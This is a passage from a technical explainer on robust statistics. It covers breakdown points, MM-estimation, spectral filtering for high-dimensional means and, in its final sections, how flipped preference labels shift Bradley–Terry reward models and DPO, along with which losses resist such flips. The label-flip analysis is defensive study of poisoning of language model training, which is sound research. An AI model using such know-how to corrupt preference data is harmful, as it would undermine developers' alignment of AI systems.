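| 3 | 10.98 | 14.98 | 10.996 |

The estimates converge to 11, where the two bad values pull upwards with a force of 4 each and the eight good values balance them by pulling downwards with a total force of 8.

### Why the scale comes first

The standard deviation of all ten values is 10.9, more than five times that of the good ones, so the errors mask themselves, as in the earlier example of ten incomes. The 40 lies only 2.3 standard deviations from the mean and the 30 only 1.4. No value in a sample of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, so a cut-off of 3 standard deviations can never reject any. In units of 2.97, the 40 lies 9.9 from the median and the 30 lies 6.6.

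An inflated scale also weakens Huber's estimator. With a standard deviation of 10.9, the clipping distance becomes 14.7 and the estimate rises from 11 to 13.7. If the 40 were 4,000, the estimate would be about 201 using the standard deviation, but still 11 using the median absolute deviation, which does not change. A bounded ψ therefore does not prevent breakdown if a single record can make the scale arbitrarily large.

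The median absolute deviation has an efficiency of only 37% on normal data, but this matters little here because, when the errors are symmetric, a small mistake in the scale changes the pulls on both sides equally and hardly affects the centre. González Cázares and Jaramillo Gil (2026), in *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics*, warn that the median absolute deviation can be unstable when the noise in successive records is strongly dependent.

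Another option is to estimate the centre and scale together. Loh describes a method by Huber that minimises Σ[ρ((xᵢ − t)/σ) + a]σ over both t and σ, where the constant a makes the scale correct on clean data. If ρ is convex, the whole expression is too, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

### The dispute over high breakdown

Huber objected to insisting on a breakdown point near 50%, partly because he put the typical rate of gross errors at 1–10%. He thought stability close to the assumed model was the most important requirement. He compared excessive optimisation to souping up a car, which makes it faster but also makes it delicate and use more fuel.

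Some estimators with a high breakdown point are inefficient. The shorth, which Tukey proposed, is the mean of the shortest half of the sample. Its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). For 10,000 records, these factors are 0.046 and 0.01. An S-estimator is the centre around which a robust measure of spread is smallest. With the biweight loss, a breakdown point of 50% requires a tuning constant of c = 1.547, which reduces the efficiency to 29%.

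Defenders of high breakdown reply that a low average error rate is falsely reassuring. Outliers can mask one another, so an analyst cannot rely on removing them first. Bad records also cluster. Suppose 5% of 1,000 records are wrong and an analyst divides the data into 100 groups of ten. By chance alone, about one group will contain three or more bad records. If three fall on the same side, they can ruin a mean that drops two values from each end. The chance that any group will contain the five needed to ruin a median is less than 1%. An adversary who chose where to place the same 50 bad records could ruin 16 of the trimmed means or ten of the medians.

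*Desirable properties, breakdown and efficiency in the linear regression model* argues more broadly against designing for efficiency. Two models may have very different optimal estimators even if statisticians can't distinguish them with any dataset, so statisticians should instead construct procedures with chosen properties, such as a high breakdown point.

In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, Xuming He (2005) saw no good reason, in most cases, to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, but he did not object to a conservative measure as long as users understood it. He found some truth in the complaint that high-breakdown estimators are locally unstable, though no more than in the claim that efficient estimators usually have low breakdown points.

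For a single quantity, the evidence favours He's view, because Huber's estimator with a robust scale combines a breakdown point of 50% with 95% efficiency. It is also stable when every record shifts slightly. *Optimal tradeoffs between variance and sensitivity, via Hellinger–Kantorovich geometry* (Jaffe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity to such shifts as the sum of the squared rates at which the estimate changes with each record. For normal data and a fixed scale, this sensitivity is 1/n for the mean and about 1.22/n for Huber's estimator with k = 1.345. The median of an odd number of records moves one for one with the middle record, so its sensitivity is 1 at any sample size.

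How much efficiency an estimator loses in exchange for a high breakdown point depends on its family. In *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026) found the lowest worst-case variance for any required breakdown point among estimators that choose the model distribution closest to the data. Once the analyst has fixed the family's other settings, the best tuning constant depends only on the required breakdown point, not on the model or the type of contamination.

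### Several solutions and MM-estimation

A redescending loss levels off, so a group of records far from the rest can create a second minimum. *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) notes that such losses are never convex. In the worked sample, the biweight with c = 4.685 × 2.97 = 13.9 has one minimum at 10 and another at 35, midway between the two errors. With each record's loss capped at 1, the total loss is 2.4 at 10 and 8.7 at 35, but an iterative calculation that starts at 30 still ends at 35.

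The objective of a non-convex M-estimator is less likely to have several stationary points when the sample is large and has few outliers. *Robustness and Tractability for Non-convex M-estimators* (2019) shows that, under certain conditions, there is then only one with high probability. Otherwise, the analyst needs a good starting point.

Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, solved this problem with MM-estimation, a three-stage method that reduces the efficiency lost in achieving a high breakdown point.

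1. Compute an initial estimate with a high breakdown point, even if it is inefficient.
2. Calculate a robust scale from the distances between the records and this estimate.
3. Keep the scale fixed and, starting from the initial estimate, minimise a redescending loss chosen for high efficiency.

In the worked sample, the first two stages can use the median and the median absolute deviation. The third stage uses the biweight, which moves the estimate from 10.5 to 10.04 after one step and then to 10, the mean of the good values.

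With suitable loss functions, the final estimate keeps the initial estimate's breakdown point. Suppose the largest possible loss is 1 in both of the last two stages, and the second stage chooses the scale so that the average loss is exactly 1/2. The third stage uses a wider loss function that is never higher than the second stage's, so the average loss at the initial estimate is at most 1/2, and minimising cannot raise it. If fewer than half of the records are bad, an estimate far from all the good records would give more than half of the records a loss of 1, pushing the average above 1/2. The bad records therefore cannot move the final estimate arbitrarily far from the good ones as long as the scale from the second stage stays bounded.

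## Regression and estimation in many dimensions

In regression, a bad record can have extreme inputs as well as an extreme outcome. Huber's estimator limits the influence of large residuals but does not protect against bad inputs. Estimating the mean of many variables at once has a similar problem, because bad records can look ordinary in each variable separately and still move the mean a long way.

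### One bad input

If six records lie on the line y = x, from (1, 1) to (6, 6), and someone mistypes the last x-value as 60, the least-squares slope falls from 1 to 0.056. The bad record has a leverage of 0.997 and a residual of only −0.17, smaller in size than those of four of the five good records.

Least absolute deviations minimises the sum of the residuals' sizes, Σ|rᵢ|, and is the regression counterpart of the median. It does no better here, with a slope of 0.053. If the correct line is tilted towards the bad record around the middle good record, (3, 3), changing the slope by b adds a total of b × (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 6b to the sizes of the good records' residuals but takes b × (60 − 3) = 57b off the bad one's. The sum therefore keeps falling until the line reaches the bad record, and the same happens for any bad input above 9.

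If the adversary also changes the outcome to, say, 6,000, the slope is about 105 under either method. One record can produce any slope, so both methods have a breakdown point of 1/n. M-estimators with a convex loss have the same weakness because they solve Σψ(rᵢ)xᵢ = 0, and a bounded ψ does not limit the product ψ(rᵢ)xᵢ if xᵢ can be any size.

### Regression with a high breakdown point

Rousseeuw proposed least median of squares in 1984. It chooses the line with the smallest median squared residual, so the largest residuals have no effect on the fit. Least trimmed squares minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals, where h is usually a little over half the sample. S-estimators minimise a robust measure of the residuals' spread. All three return y = x in the example, because that line fits five of the six records exactly.

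With h = 4, an adversary must replace three records to break least trimmed squares in this sample. After two replacements, four good records still lie exactly on the correct line, and any other line can pass through at most three records, one good and two bad. With three replacements, the adversary can put the bad records on a steep line through one good record. That line fits four records exactly, while the correct line fits only three.

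In a regression with p coefficients, the adversary needs at most ⌊(n − p)/2⌋ + 1 replacements to break any regression-equivariant estimator. An estimator is regression-equivariant if adding c times an input to the outcome changes that input's coefficient by c and leaves the others unchanged. Least trimmed squares reaches this limit with the best choice of h, and in large samples all three methods can have a breakdown point of 1/2.

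This protection makes estimates less precise on clean normal data. The error of least median of squares shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/3). Least trimmed squares has an efficiency of about 7% at the highest breakdown point, and S-estimators are as inefficient in regression as they are when estimating a single quantity. Analysts therefore often use these estimators as the starting point for Yohai's MM-estimation, which can raise the efficiency to 95%.

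The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. The criteria have many local minima, so software usually draws p records at random, fits them exactly, calculates the criterion for all the data and repeats. For least trimmed squares, it can improve each fit by keeping the h records with the smallest residuals, refitting to those, and repeating until nothing changes. The search needs at least one draw with no bad records. The table shows how many draws give a 99% chance of this in a large sample.

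| Coefficients | 10% bad | 30% bad | 50% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 17 |
| 10 | 11 | 161 | 4,714 |
| 50 | 892 | 256 million | 5.2 quadrillion |

*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the then-recent high-breakdown methods seemed unusable even for a medium-sized regression, with a matrix of about 2,000 by 50. The table supports his complaint if half the data may be bad, but the search is easy at 10% contamination.

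### Ordinary-looking records that move a mean

In a normal population in d dimensions, with centre 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a typical record lies about √d from the centre. This is because its squared distance is the sum of d squares that average 1. For d = 10,000, the typical distance is 100, and nearly all records lie between 97 and 103 from the centre.

Now suppose 1% of the records are bad, each with the value 1 in all 10,000 coordinates. A value one standard deviation above the mean is unremarkable, and each bad record is √10,000 = 100 from the centre, the same as a good one. But the bad records all lie in the same direction, so they move the mean by 0.01 in every coordinate, a total shift of 0.01 × 100 = 1. In general, a fraction ε of such records in d dimensions shifts the mean by ε√d.

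Random errors of the same size would do little harm, because they would point in different directions and largely cancel out. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that an analyst needs to find only the bad records that together push the mean in one direction.

### Three medians

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each variable separately. Each of the 10,000 medians is off by 0.0127, the maximum bias in one dimension at 1% contamination. Together they give a Euclidean error of 1.27, which is larger than the mean's error on these data.

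The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the records. Each record pulls on the estimate with the same force at any distance. If the estimate moves a distance δ from the true centre, the good records pull it back with an average force of about δ/√d. This balances the pull of the bad records when (1 − ε)δ/√d = ε, which gives an error of 1.01 in the example. Like the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median has a breakdown point of 1/2 but an error that grows with √d.

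The Tukey median depends on the depth of a point, which is the smallest share of records on one side of any plane through it. The Tukey median is the deepest point. A short argument shows that its error does not grow with the dimension:

1. Every plane through the true centre has half of the clean records on each side, so the centre's depth is at least (1 − ε)/2.
2. Take a point at distance δ from the centre and the plane through it at right angles to the line joining them. The far side holds (1 − ε)Φ(−δ) of clean records and at most ε of bad ones.
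3. This point can be the deepest only if (1 − ε)Φ(−δ) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2, so δ is at most Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))).

At 1% contamination, the bound is 0.025 in any number of dimensions. It goes to infinity at ε = 1/3, the Tukey median's breakdown point for a normal population.

The Tukey median is useful only if an analyst can compute it. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) note that the best known algorithms for it take time exponential in the dimension d, and that researchers have proved similar hardness results for essentially all the classical robust estimators.

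### Why M-estimators break down at 1/(d + 1)

An estimator is affine equivariant if rotating, stretching or shearing the data changes the estimate in the same way. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians lack this property. M-estimators that fit the centre and the covariance matrix together can have it, but Ricardo Maronna showed in 1976 that their breakdown point in d dimensions is at most 1/(d + 1).

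The reason is that such an estimator rescales the data until the weighted records have a variance of 1 in each of the d directions, or d in total. Let K be the most that one record can contribute to this total. The adversary then has two options:

- Placing the bad records far out in a single direction adds εK to a variance that must equal 1. If ε exceeds 1/K, the estimated spread grows without limit.
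- Placing them at the centre adds nothing. The good records must then supply the whole total, and if (1 − ε)K is less than d, the estimated spread collapses.

A larger K makes the first attack easier and the second harder. The best compromise is K = d + 1, where both succeed at ε = 1/(d + 1). With 10,000 variables, this is about 0.01%, so 1% contamination is about a hundred times the level at which both attacks succeed.

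The table shows the worst-case errors in the example in a very large sample, with bad records added to the good ones.

| Estimator | Breakdown point | Largest error for d = 10,000, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | unlimited |
| Mean, after discarding records beyond distance 100 or so | – | about 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 | 1.27 |
| Geometric median | 1/2 | 1.01 |
| Affine-equivariant M-estimator | at most 1/10,001 | unlimited |
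| Tukey median | 1/3 | at most 0.025 |
| Lower limit for any estimator | – | 0.0127 |

### A shifted mean leaves a trace in the covariance

In 2016 two groups found fast methods that avoid the factor √d. Both methods use the fact that a small set of records can move the mean far only if those records lie far from the rest, which raises the variance.

Suppose a share ε of the records moves the mean by δ in some direction. These records must lie δ/ε out in that direction on average, so their mean squared distance is at least (δ/ε)², and they add at least about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and the variance along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) rises from 1 to 100. The variance of each coordinate stays almost exactly 1, so the change can't be seen in any single coordinate.

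An adversary who can replace good records can shift the mean slightly without being detected. For example, the adversary can choose any direction, take the 1% of records that are lowest along it, and reflect them to the same distance on the other side of the true centre. This moves the mean by 0.053 but leaves the sum of squares unchanged, so the variance about the true centre is still exactly 1. For small ε, a shift of this kind is of order ε√log(1/ε), and no check based on variances alone can detect it.

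### The spectral filter

The 2016 method of Diakonikolas and colleagues assumes that the covariance of the clean data is known, so the analyst can rescale the data to have variance 1 in every direction.

1. Discard records that are obviously too far away, for instance those several times √d from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Calculate the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining records.
3. Find the direction in which the variance is largest. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard software can approximate quickly.
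4. If that variance is at most 1 plus a small allowance of order ε log(1/ε), stop and report the mean.
5. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the mean along that direction. Look for a distance beyond which there are several times more records than a normal distribution would produce.
6. Remove the records beyond that distance and return to step 2.

In the example, the first pass finds the direction (1, 1, …, 1). The good records' positions along it, relative to the contaminated mean, cluster around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the bad records are all at 99. A cut-off of 10 removes every bad record and almost no good ones. The variance falls back to 1 and the filter stops.

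A suitable cut-off always exists in step 5. The good records cannot account for the excess variance, so it must come from the bad ones. These make up at most a share ε of the data, so they must lie far out to contribute that much. If no distance had too many records beyond it, the total variance would be lower. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that at least two-thirds of the records removed in each pass are bad, so the data become cleaner even though some good records are also removed.

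The stopping rule also bounds the error. If the largest variance is 1 + λ, the mean is off by no more than a multiple of √(ελ) plus a small shift that cannot be detected from the variances, even if bad records remain. This bound depends on the assumed covariance being right and on ε being no larger than assumed. If the clean data vary more in one direction than the analyst thinks, the filter will remove genuine records.

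When only an upper bound on the variance is known, the clean data may have long tails and no fixed cut-off is safe. The 2017 version by Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore chooses the cut-off at random, so that on average it removes more bad records than good ones.

The filter needs roughly d/ε² records, ignoring logarithmic factors, or 100 million in the example. Even without contamination, an error of 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions would take the same number, because the mean of n clean records has a typical error of √(d/n). With one million records, the sampling error is 0.1, and random variation alone raises the largest variance to about 1.21. The allowance in step 4 must be larger to account for this, but the attack in the example would still stand out.

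The problem is harder when the covariance is unknown. The mean of the product of two coordinates is their covariance, so a filter can estimate the covariances too, by checking the products for excess variation. This takes about d²/ε² records, or a trillion in the example.

### The parallel method of Lai, Rao and Vempala

Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016), in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, independently published a method with an error of order ε√log d when bad records are added to the data. It uses the directions of least variance because the direction of greatest variance can be misleading. An adversary can place a few bad records far out on both sides of the centre along one line, and use the rest to shift the mean in a perpendicular direction.

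Their algorithm first removes or shrinks distant records. The bad records that remain can add only about εd to the total variance, so in the half of the directions with the least variance, the excess is at most about 2ε in each. By the argument above, the mean can be off by only about ε in those directions, so the algorithm uses it there. It then repeats the procedure on the other half until one direction is left, where it takes the median.

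With d = 10,000 dimensions, the method takes about 14 rounds. Each round adds an error of order ε at right angles to the errors from the other rounds, so the total error grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The factor √log d is about 3 here, compared with 100 for √d. The method took at most a couple of seconds on a laptop for 5,000 records in 500 dimensions.

### Tests on simulated and genetic data

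Diakonikolas and colleagues compared the two methods with older ones at 10% contamination in 100 to 400 dimensions, with 1,000 records per dimension. The errors of the geometric median, the plain mean and the mean after discarding distant records all grew with the dimension. The filter had almost the same error as the mean of the good records alone, and Lai and colleagues' method was the second most accurate.

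They also used genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans, which resembles a map of Europe when plotted in two dimensions. Adding a few bad records destroyed the map, and the filter largely restored it. However, the filter also removed some genuine records from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Turkey had only four people in the dataset, and a filter cannot distinguish a small genuine group from errors.

These results depended on tuning. With the cut-offs from the theory, the filter removed no bad records in many realistic tests. The researchers instead adjusted the cut-off until it removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share ε. An analyst who guesses ε badly should expect worse results than those in the experiments, where the true value was known.

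### Filtering a regression

The filter also works for regression, because least squares chooses the coefficients at which the mean of the records' gradients is zero. Each record's gradient, 2(fitted value − y)x, is the derivative of its squared residual with respect to the coefficients.

In the six-record example, the slope gradients of the five good records average −4 at the least-squares line. All six gradients must sum to zero there, so the bad record's gradient is about 20. If 1% of the records are bad, their average gradient must be 99 times that of the good records and opposite in sign. A bad fit therefore produces excess variance in the gradients, just as a shifted mean does in the data.

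Diakonikolas and Kane describe two ways to use this. One replaces the average gradient with a robust estimate at every step of the fitting. The other, which is much faster in practice, fits the model normally, filters the gradients, and refits until the filter removes nothing more. If the clean inputs have bounded fourth moments and vary in every direction, the error in the coefficients is of order √ε, even when the adversary can change inputs as well as outcomes. Unlike the search through random subsets, this method does not become exponentially slower as the number of coefficients grows. But this accuracy is guaranteed only for a small enough ε, not up to one half.

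With six records, the filter would probably fail. The largest good gradient is −19, almost the same size as the bad one, so the bad one doesn't stand out. Least trimmed squares is better for a small problem.

### Error rates under different assumptions

The smallest achievable error depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. The table gives the rates in large samples when the standard deviation is 1, leaving out constant factors. None depends on the dimension d.

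| Clean data | Adversary | Unlimited computation | Known efficient methods | Efficient rate at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, known covariance | adds records | ε | ε | 0.01 |
| Normal, known covariance | replaces records | ε | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, known covariance | replaces records | ε√log(1/ε) | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Bounded fourth moments, known covariance | replaces records | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.03 |
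| Bounded covariance only | replaces records | √ε | √ε | 0.10 |

The last rate follows from a simple case. A clean population with variance of about 1 could have 1% of its probability at a distance of 10, which contributes 0.1 to the mean. An adversary can delete that 1%, or add it to a population that lacks it, and the analyst cannot tell which happened. At 1% contamination, moving from normal data to bounded covariance raises the error by a factor of about ten, while the lack of an efficient method for normal data raises it by a factor of about two.

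### The gap between statistical and computational limits

Only the second row of the table has a gap between what is possible and what efficient methods achieve. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, give evidence that the gap is unavoidable. Their evidence concerns statistical query algorithms, which learn about the data only through averages of chosen functions, each known to limited precision. The filter and most other known techniques are of this kind.

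In their proof, the adversary hides the corruption in a single direction. The data are exactly normal in every other direction, and the adversary matches the first m moments of a normal distribution in the hidden one. Averages of products of up to m coordinates therefore contain no information about the corruption. The algorithm must either examine products of m + 1 coordinates, of which there are about d^(m+1), or guess the direction from exponentially many candidates. As ε shrinks, the adversary can match more moments relative to the accuracy required, so the work grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε.

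They also found an algorithm that achieves error of order ε by checking these higher moments. It runs in time about d^(C√log(1/ε)) for some constant C, which is polynomial in d for fixed ε. The gap also disappears if the adversary can only add records, because the matching construction requires deleting some good ones.

For an ordinary mean, this gap matters little in practice. The factor √log(1/ε) is 2.1 at ε = 1% and 3.7 at one in a million. The gaps in the number of records needed matter more. Suppose an analyst knows that at most k of the d coordinates of the mean are nonzero. With unlimited computation, the analyst needs a number of records proportional to k log(d/k), while the known efficient methods need k² log(d/k). For k = 10 and d = 10,000, these figures are about 70 and 700, compared with 10,000 for a method that ignores the sparsity. Estimating a covariance matrix to within a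 constant factor in every direction takes about d records in principle, but efficient methods use about d². In both cases, the lower bounds for statistical query algorithms nearly match the efficient methods, even if the adversary can only add records.

Peng and Neykov's limit for every ε below one half also covers the sparse case. With unlimited computation, the number of records needed is proportional to k log(ed/k)/(1 − 2ε).

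Lower bounds of this kind show that a problem is hard for a class of algorithms, not for every algorithm. Researchers often support them with the low-degree method, which predicts that a problem is hard if no simple polynomial of the data can solve it. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) reports that this method fails on a closely related problem, finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains many of the records. The computational gap for the mean is therefore well supported but not certain.

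### Recent work on weaker and stronger adversaries

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 concerns how the limits change when the adversary has less freedom. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) studies an adversary who can only make records go missing, each with a probability of up to ε that may depend on its value. Unlike in Huber's model, the analyst can then make the error as small as they like by collecting more data. Missing records can lower the density at any point by at most a factor of 1 − ε, whereas moving the centre of a normal distribution changes the density in the tails by an unlimited factor. The analyst can therefore identify the true centre from the tails. But there is strong evidence that here too, any computationally efficient method needs many more records than the statistical limit.

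Another restricted adversary can shift only the centre of the distribution that each bad record is drawn from. Kotekal and Gao's 2025 result, which Peng and Neykov cite, covers normal data. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) also covers other distributions, such as the Laplace, and shows that any target accuracy is achievable with enough data. Its method gets a rough estimate from an ordinary robust estimator and then refines it.

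*Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) ranks adversaries by strength. The weakest replaces a random share ε of the records with fresh draws from the clean population, which moves the mean by about √(εd/n), or 0.001 in the example with 100 million records. An adversary who reads the data before choosing the replacements can force a change of order ε, or 0.01, however large the sample is.

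The standard analysis of the filter assumes that ε is a small constant, but *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives polynomial-time algorithms for ε close to one half. For data with bounded covariance, their error is optimal up to a constant factor. The algorithms rely on sum-of-squares programming, which solves a sequence of increasingly large convex problems. The 2017 experiments avoided convex methods of this type because solvers then could not handle matrices with more than about 100 rows, so for now these algorithms are mainly of theoretical interest.

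## How one flipped preference moves a fitted model

A single label flip only swaps the winner and the loser of a preference comparison, but it can change a fitted score by a large or even infinite amount because the models developers fit put no upper or lower limit on scores.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model of comparisons in 1952. Each item has a score s, and the probability that A beats B is

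p = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a score gap of 0 into a 50% chance that A wins, a gap of 1 into 73% and a gap of 4.6 into 99%. If A wins with probability p, the gap is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so only the gaps have meaning.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, producing 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses were equally hard to judge, this rate would mean that 84% of contractors preferred one response and 16% the other. Labels can therefore conflict often without anyone making a mistake.

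### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

A reward model extends the Bradley–Terry model to responses that no annotator has seen. It is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. If y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser, developers fit the model by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This loss is small when the model already scores the labeled winner much higher than the loser. When a label contradicts the model by a wide margin, the loss grows roughly linearly with that margin, as Huber's loss does for large residuals. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually train on the comparisons for only one pass to avoid overfitting.

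In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model, called the policy π, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model, π_ref. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and β scales the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known form of the policy that maximises the RLHF objective:

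π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between their rewards. The DPO loss is therefore −log σ(g), with

g = β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

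This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores.

Both methods can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, the starting model is equally likely to produce either, and β is 0.1, a common setting. The optimal policy is then 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely to produce A as B.

### Two responses and 100 comparisons

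If A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the loss is lowest when the model predicts that A wins with probability p. The fitted gap is then log(p / (1 − p)). The table shows how flipping one comparison out of 100 changes it.

| A's wins | Fitted gap | After flipping one win | After flipping one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 2.31 |
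| 99 | 4.60 | 3.89 | infinite |

Flipping a win lowers the gap 17 times as much at 99 wins as at 60. The reason lies in the slope of the log odds:

d/dp [log p − log(1 − p)] = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p))

One flip among n comparisons changes p by 1/n, so it changes the gap by about 1 / (n p(1 − p)). With 100 comparisons, this gives 0.042 at 60 wins, which is nearly exact. At 99 wins it gives 1.01, but the true change when a flip reduces the wins to 98 is 0.70, because the slope of the gap falls quickly as p moves away from 1.

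A binary label does not limit the damage from a flipped preference, because the influence function of an M-estimator divides a record's pull by the average curvature of the loss function. A win for A pulls the gap up with force 1 − p and a loss pulls it down with force p, so neither pull can exceed 1. But the curvature is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the comparisons become one-sided. Dividing by it gives an influence of 1/p for a win and −1/(1 − p) for a loss. At p = 0.99, a loss has an influence of −100 and a win only about 1.

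The breakdown point also depends on the data. The gap becomes infinite once A has no losses left, so an adversary who can only flip labels needs 40 flips if A has won 60 of 100 comparisons, but only one if A has won 99. A penalty on large scores would keep the gap finite, but when A has few losses, the fit would still depend heavily on them.

The same flip changes the predicted probability by only one percentage point at any p. A large change in the gap therefore matters less when A and B are the only items than when the model uses the gap to predict other comparisons. Suppose A beats C in 99 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 98 of 100, and no one has compared A with B. The fitted gap between A and B is 4.60 − 3.89 = 0.70, so the model predicts that A will beat B 67% of the time. Flipping one of A's wins lowers the prediction to 50%, while flipping A's only loss raises it to 100%.

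Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied this kind of chain with the same shares. At these values, the prediction for A against B changes about 22 times as fast as A's share against C. They also derived a formula for how common such sensitivity is. It implies that if the two known shares were equally likely to take any values between 0 and 1, a small change in one would move the prediction more than twice as far in 7% of cases and more than ten times as far in 0.3%. The problem is therefore mostly confined to chains of strong preferences that nearly cancel.

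### The fixed shift in the gradient

Most responses in a training set appear in only a few comparisons, so their scores depend on features they share with other responses. In a linear reward model the score is θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features and θ a list of weights. Let v = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) be the feature difference between winner and loser. With the correct label, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ is −(1 − σ(θ·v))v. With the flipped label, it is σ(θ·v)v. The flip therefore adds exactly v to the gradient, whatever the current weights.

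*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies the same result to DPO when the policy's log probabilities are linear in the features, apart from the normalising constant. The shift is then βv. Swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of v, so an analyst can calculate the size of the shift before training and without knowing which labels are wrong. Yang and colleagues use these sizes to build a trimmed version of DPO.

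How far the weights themselves move also depends on the curvature. For a reward model fitted to N comparisons, a single flip changes the weights by approximately

−H⁻¹v / N, where H is the average of σ(θ·v)(1 − σ(θ·v)) v vᵀ over all comparisons

With a single feature and v = 1 throughout, H is p(1 − p), which gives the same result as in the two-item case. With more features, H also depends on how many comparisons provide information about each one. Suppose the two responses differ only in length in 990 comparisons and only in politeness in another 10, each time by one unit, and the longer or politer response wins 60% of the time in each group. Flipping one of these wins shifts the gradient by a vector of norm 1 in either group. But a flip in the first group lowers the weight on length by 0.004, while a flip in the second lowers the weight on politeness by 0.41, to zero.

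Yang and colleagues bound the change in the weights by dividing the largest possible change in the average gradient by a curvature constant. This constant is the product of β², the smallest σ(1 − σ) of any comparison used in training, and the smallest variance of the feature differences in any direction that training can change. One comparison with a fitted probability of 0.99 is enough to lower the smallest σ(1 − σ) from its maximum of 0.25 to 0.0099. A small constant makes the guarantee weak, and they acknowledge that the constant can be small. They also assume that training stays within a bounded region around the starting weights.

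Flipping a preference shifts the gradient of the reward model's loss by the gradient of the gap between the two responses' scores. This shift is constant only if the gap is linear in the weights. In a neural network with every layer trained, the shift changes during training.

### How other losses respond to implausible labels

Sufficiently extreme records have no influence on redescending estimators, and the same idea can be applied to comparisons. A well-fitted model gives a very low probability to a flipped label on a pair with an obvious winner, so a loss could ignore that label. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) examines which versions of DPO do this. The analysis adds a small share of flipped pairs to clean data and lets the reward gap of those pairs grow without limit in the wrong direction. A loss is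 redescending if the influence of the added pairs then falls to zero.

The influence of a flipped preference is a weight multiplied by the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log probabilities. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that these gradients are bounded, so the weight determines whether the influence of a badly wrong label shrinks toward zero. For DPO the weight is σ(−g), which approaches 1 as g goes to minus infinity. A badly wrong label therefore keeps its full influence, as a distant record does with Huber's estimator.

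Identity preference optimization (IPO), an alternative to direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a squared loss to bring the gap close to a fixed target. Its weight on a flipped preference is unbounded, as it is for an outlier in the mean. Conservative DPO assumes that each label is wrong with probability c, and its weight approaches 1 − c, or 0.9 if c is 0.1. Robust DPO subtracts the expected effect of random flips at rate c, much as an analyst who knows the flip rate can recover a true share from an observed one. This raises the limit to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c), which is 1.125 for c = 0.1 and 3 for c = 0.4.

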